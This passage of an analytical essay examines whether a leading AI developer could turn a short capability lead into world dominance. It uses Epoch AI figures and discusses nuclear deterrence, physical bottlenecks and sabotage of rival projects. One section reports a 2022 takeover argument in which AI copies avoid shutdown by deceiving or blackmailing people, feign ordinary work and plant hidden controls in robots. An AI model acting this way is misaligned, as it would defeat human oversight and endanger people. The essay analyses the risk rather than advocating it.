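Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a typical model has led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company can lead for longer than its model does, since its next model sometimes takes the top place, as when OpenAI's o3-pro replaced o3.

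Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on them, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag varies with the task. In October 2026 the best open model was six to seven months behind at hacking, and in September open models were about seven months behind at checking the assembly of IKEA furniture. The overall figure may also be a little low. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points on its index, which the frontier gains in nearly seven months at its recent pace of 14 points a year.

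The gap between countries has been wider. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The table above uses these delays. With growth of 2.7 times a year, a leader would go from a quarter of world output to just over half only with the 14-month lead.

The leader's advantage might increase if AI took over AI research. A company with the best AI systems for research could use them to build even better ones while its rivals fell behind. Public evidence does not yet show this happening. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores have risen at a steady rate since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That rate is more than double the 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Open models may have fallen a month further behind, but that change is too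 small to mean much. AI research also still depends heavily on people, since OpenAI's own agents cannot finish most longer research tasks alone.

The gap could still widen. If AI did nearly all the research, progress might become much faster, and a four-month lag would then mean a much larger difference in ability. A company's real lead may also be longer than its public one, because the index leaves out most models that companies keep to themselves. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, ran on an unreleased model. Followers learn from the leader's published results and from the output of models they can pay to use. A leader that stopped selling access would slow them down, but it would lose the income that pays for its chips.

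### Winning by numbers

According to a well-known argument from 2022, AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the developer of the first human-level system could use the same machines to run a huge number of copies. Estimates at the time, based on such a system arriving around 2036, implied that several hundred million copies could run for a year. That was over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They came from a forecast of how much computing a future system would need, and models have since begun to reason at length before answering, which uses more computing per task.

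The rest of the argument does not depend on the exact numbers. The copies could earn money, rent more machines and look for cheaper ways to run themselves. To avoid a shutdown, they might pay people to rent servers for them, or deceive or blackmail people into doing so. They might also pretend to be doing their ordinary work for a company. Once they had a few safe sites, they could design weapons, build robots or plant hidden controls in the robots people were buying.

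Rival AI systems would be an obvious defence against domination. According to the argument, they would not help if AI systems everywhere had aims that differed from people's and were willing to act together, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI compared with that of humanity. This is a serious point about a world in which nearly all AI is misaligned and cooperating, but it assumes that the rivals have already united. A contest between separate AI systems would depend on how many copies each could run. A developer with a tenth of the world's AI chips could run about a tenth of the copies if its models needed as much computing as everyone else's.

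### Chips, energy and factories

A rival that has copied the leader's model may still be much weaker. It can download an open model in hours, but it needs chips and electricity to run many copies, and factories to turn their designs into weapons. Expanding any of these takes years. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than three years from the start of construction to full production, and by 2025 buyers of large gas turbines for power stations had to wait several years.

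Physical limits slow the leader too. Forethought works through the case of a company that is the only one with frontier AI. Suppose it acquires machines and factories worth $1 trillion, and its monopoly lasts another nine months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

and the company would own more than everyone else combined. Forethought at first thought that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, in which case the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had first improved itself rapidly through better software, which needs no new factories.

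The company would also need its government to leave it alone. It might lobby, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make officials dependent on its services, but a government that saw a private firm building enough industry to equip an army would have strong reasons to step in.

The slow growth of factories is probably the best reason to expect short leads to stay small, but it applies less to weapons that need little new hardware. A cyberattack runs on computers that already exist, so a leader might be able to disable its rivals' power stations long before it could build more of its own.

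### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, with about 12,000 warheads between them. An actor that wanted to dominate them would have to prevent retaliation, and near-success would not be enough. Suppose an enemy has 200 missiles and the attacker can destroy each one with a probability of 99%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

and on average two missiles survive. Some of the targets would be on submarines, which are built to be hard to find.

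AI might weaken this protection. Better sensors and analysis could help an attacker track submarines, and cheap interceptors could shoot down the few missiles that got through. Launches might also fail together, because an attacker that broke into the enemy's command system could stop them all at once. These possibilities are all uncertain, and an attacker could not fully test its plan before relying on it.

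Nuclear threats are also more believable against some moves than others. A state might launch its missiles to avoid being conquered, but probably not because a rival's economy was growing too fast. An actor that gained power through trade and technology might never give its rivals a clear reason to use their weapons. But a nuclear state willing to fight for its independence could refuse demands that threatened its survival, and the actor would fall short of domination as defined here. A superorganism that treated the loss of most of its copies as a temporary setback would be harder to deter than a human government.

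Nuclear weapons also create their own danger. As the Foresight Institute chapter points out, a state has a reason to destroy a rival that it expects will soon take over the world, even if the takeover is actually impossible. This is the same problem of shifting power, but between nuclear-armed states.

### Sabotaging a rival's project

States could try to stop a rival's AI project by means short of nuclear war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. The sabotage might start with spying and covert attacks on the computers used for training, with bombing data centres as a last resort. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from making a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called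 this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threat of sabotage could be effective even if an attack would only delay the leader's project. If the leader is four months ahead, a four-month delay removes the lead. A saboteur also does not need the best AI. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received them, for about $1,000 per version. A browser is a much easier target than a guarded data centre, but the result shows that a follower can still do damage.

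Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a decisive advance in AI might be a software change that nobody outside the company noticed. States would have to decide beforehand how much progress was too much, even though each new model would be only a little better than the last. They would also have to act before the rival had done them any harm. If they waited too long, the rival might be able to defend itself, and if they acted too early, they might start a war over a project that would never have given anyone control of the world. Whoever was ahead could also spread the work over many sites or hide it, which would make spying and sabotage harder.

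Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that states could reduce these risks by making clear how they would respond to different provocations, and by putting large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures might help to keep a conflict small, but they would not show a government when its rival was close to a decisive advance.

Better AI may also strengthen defences. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. That was more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners were using to repair their systems. A state with the best AI could secure its own systems first and leave its rivals to find their own flaws.

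Advanced AI could also carry out sabotage against rivals. If a leader four months ahead set all its rivals back by another ten months, its lead would grow to 14 months, as long as any that Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models. With output growing by a factor of 2.7 each year, the longer lead would raise the leader's final share of world output from 32% to 52%.
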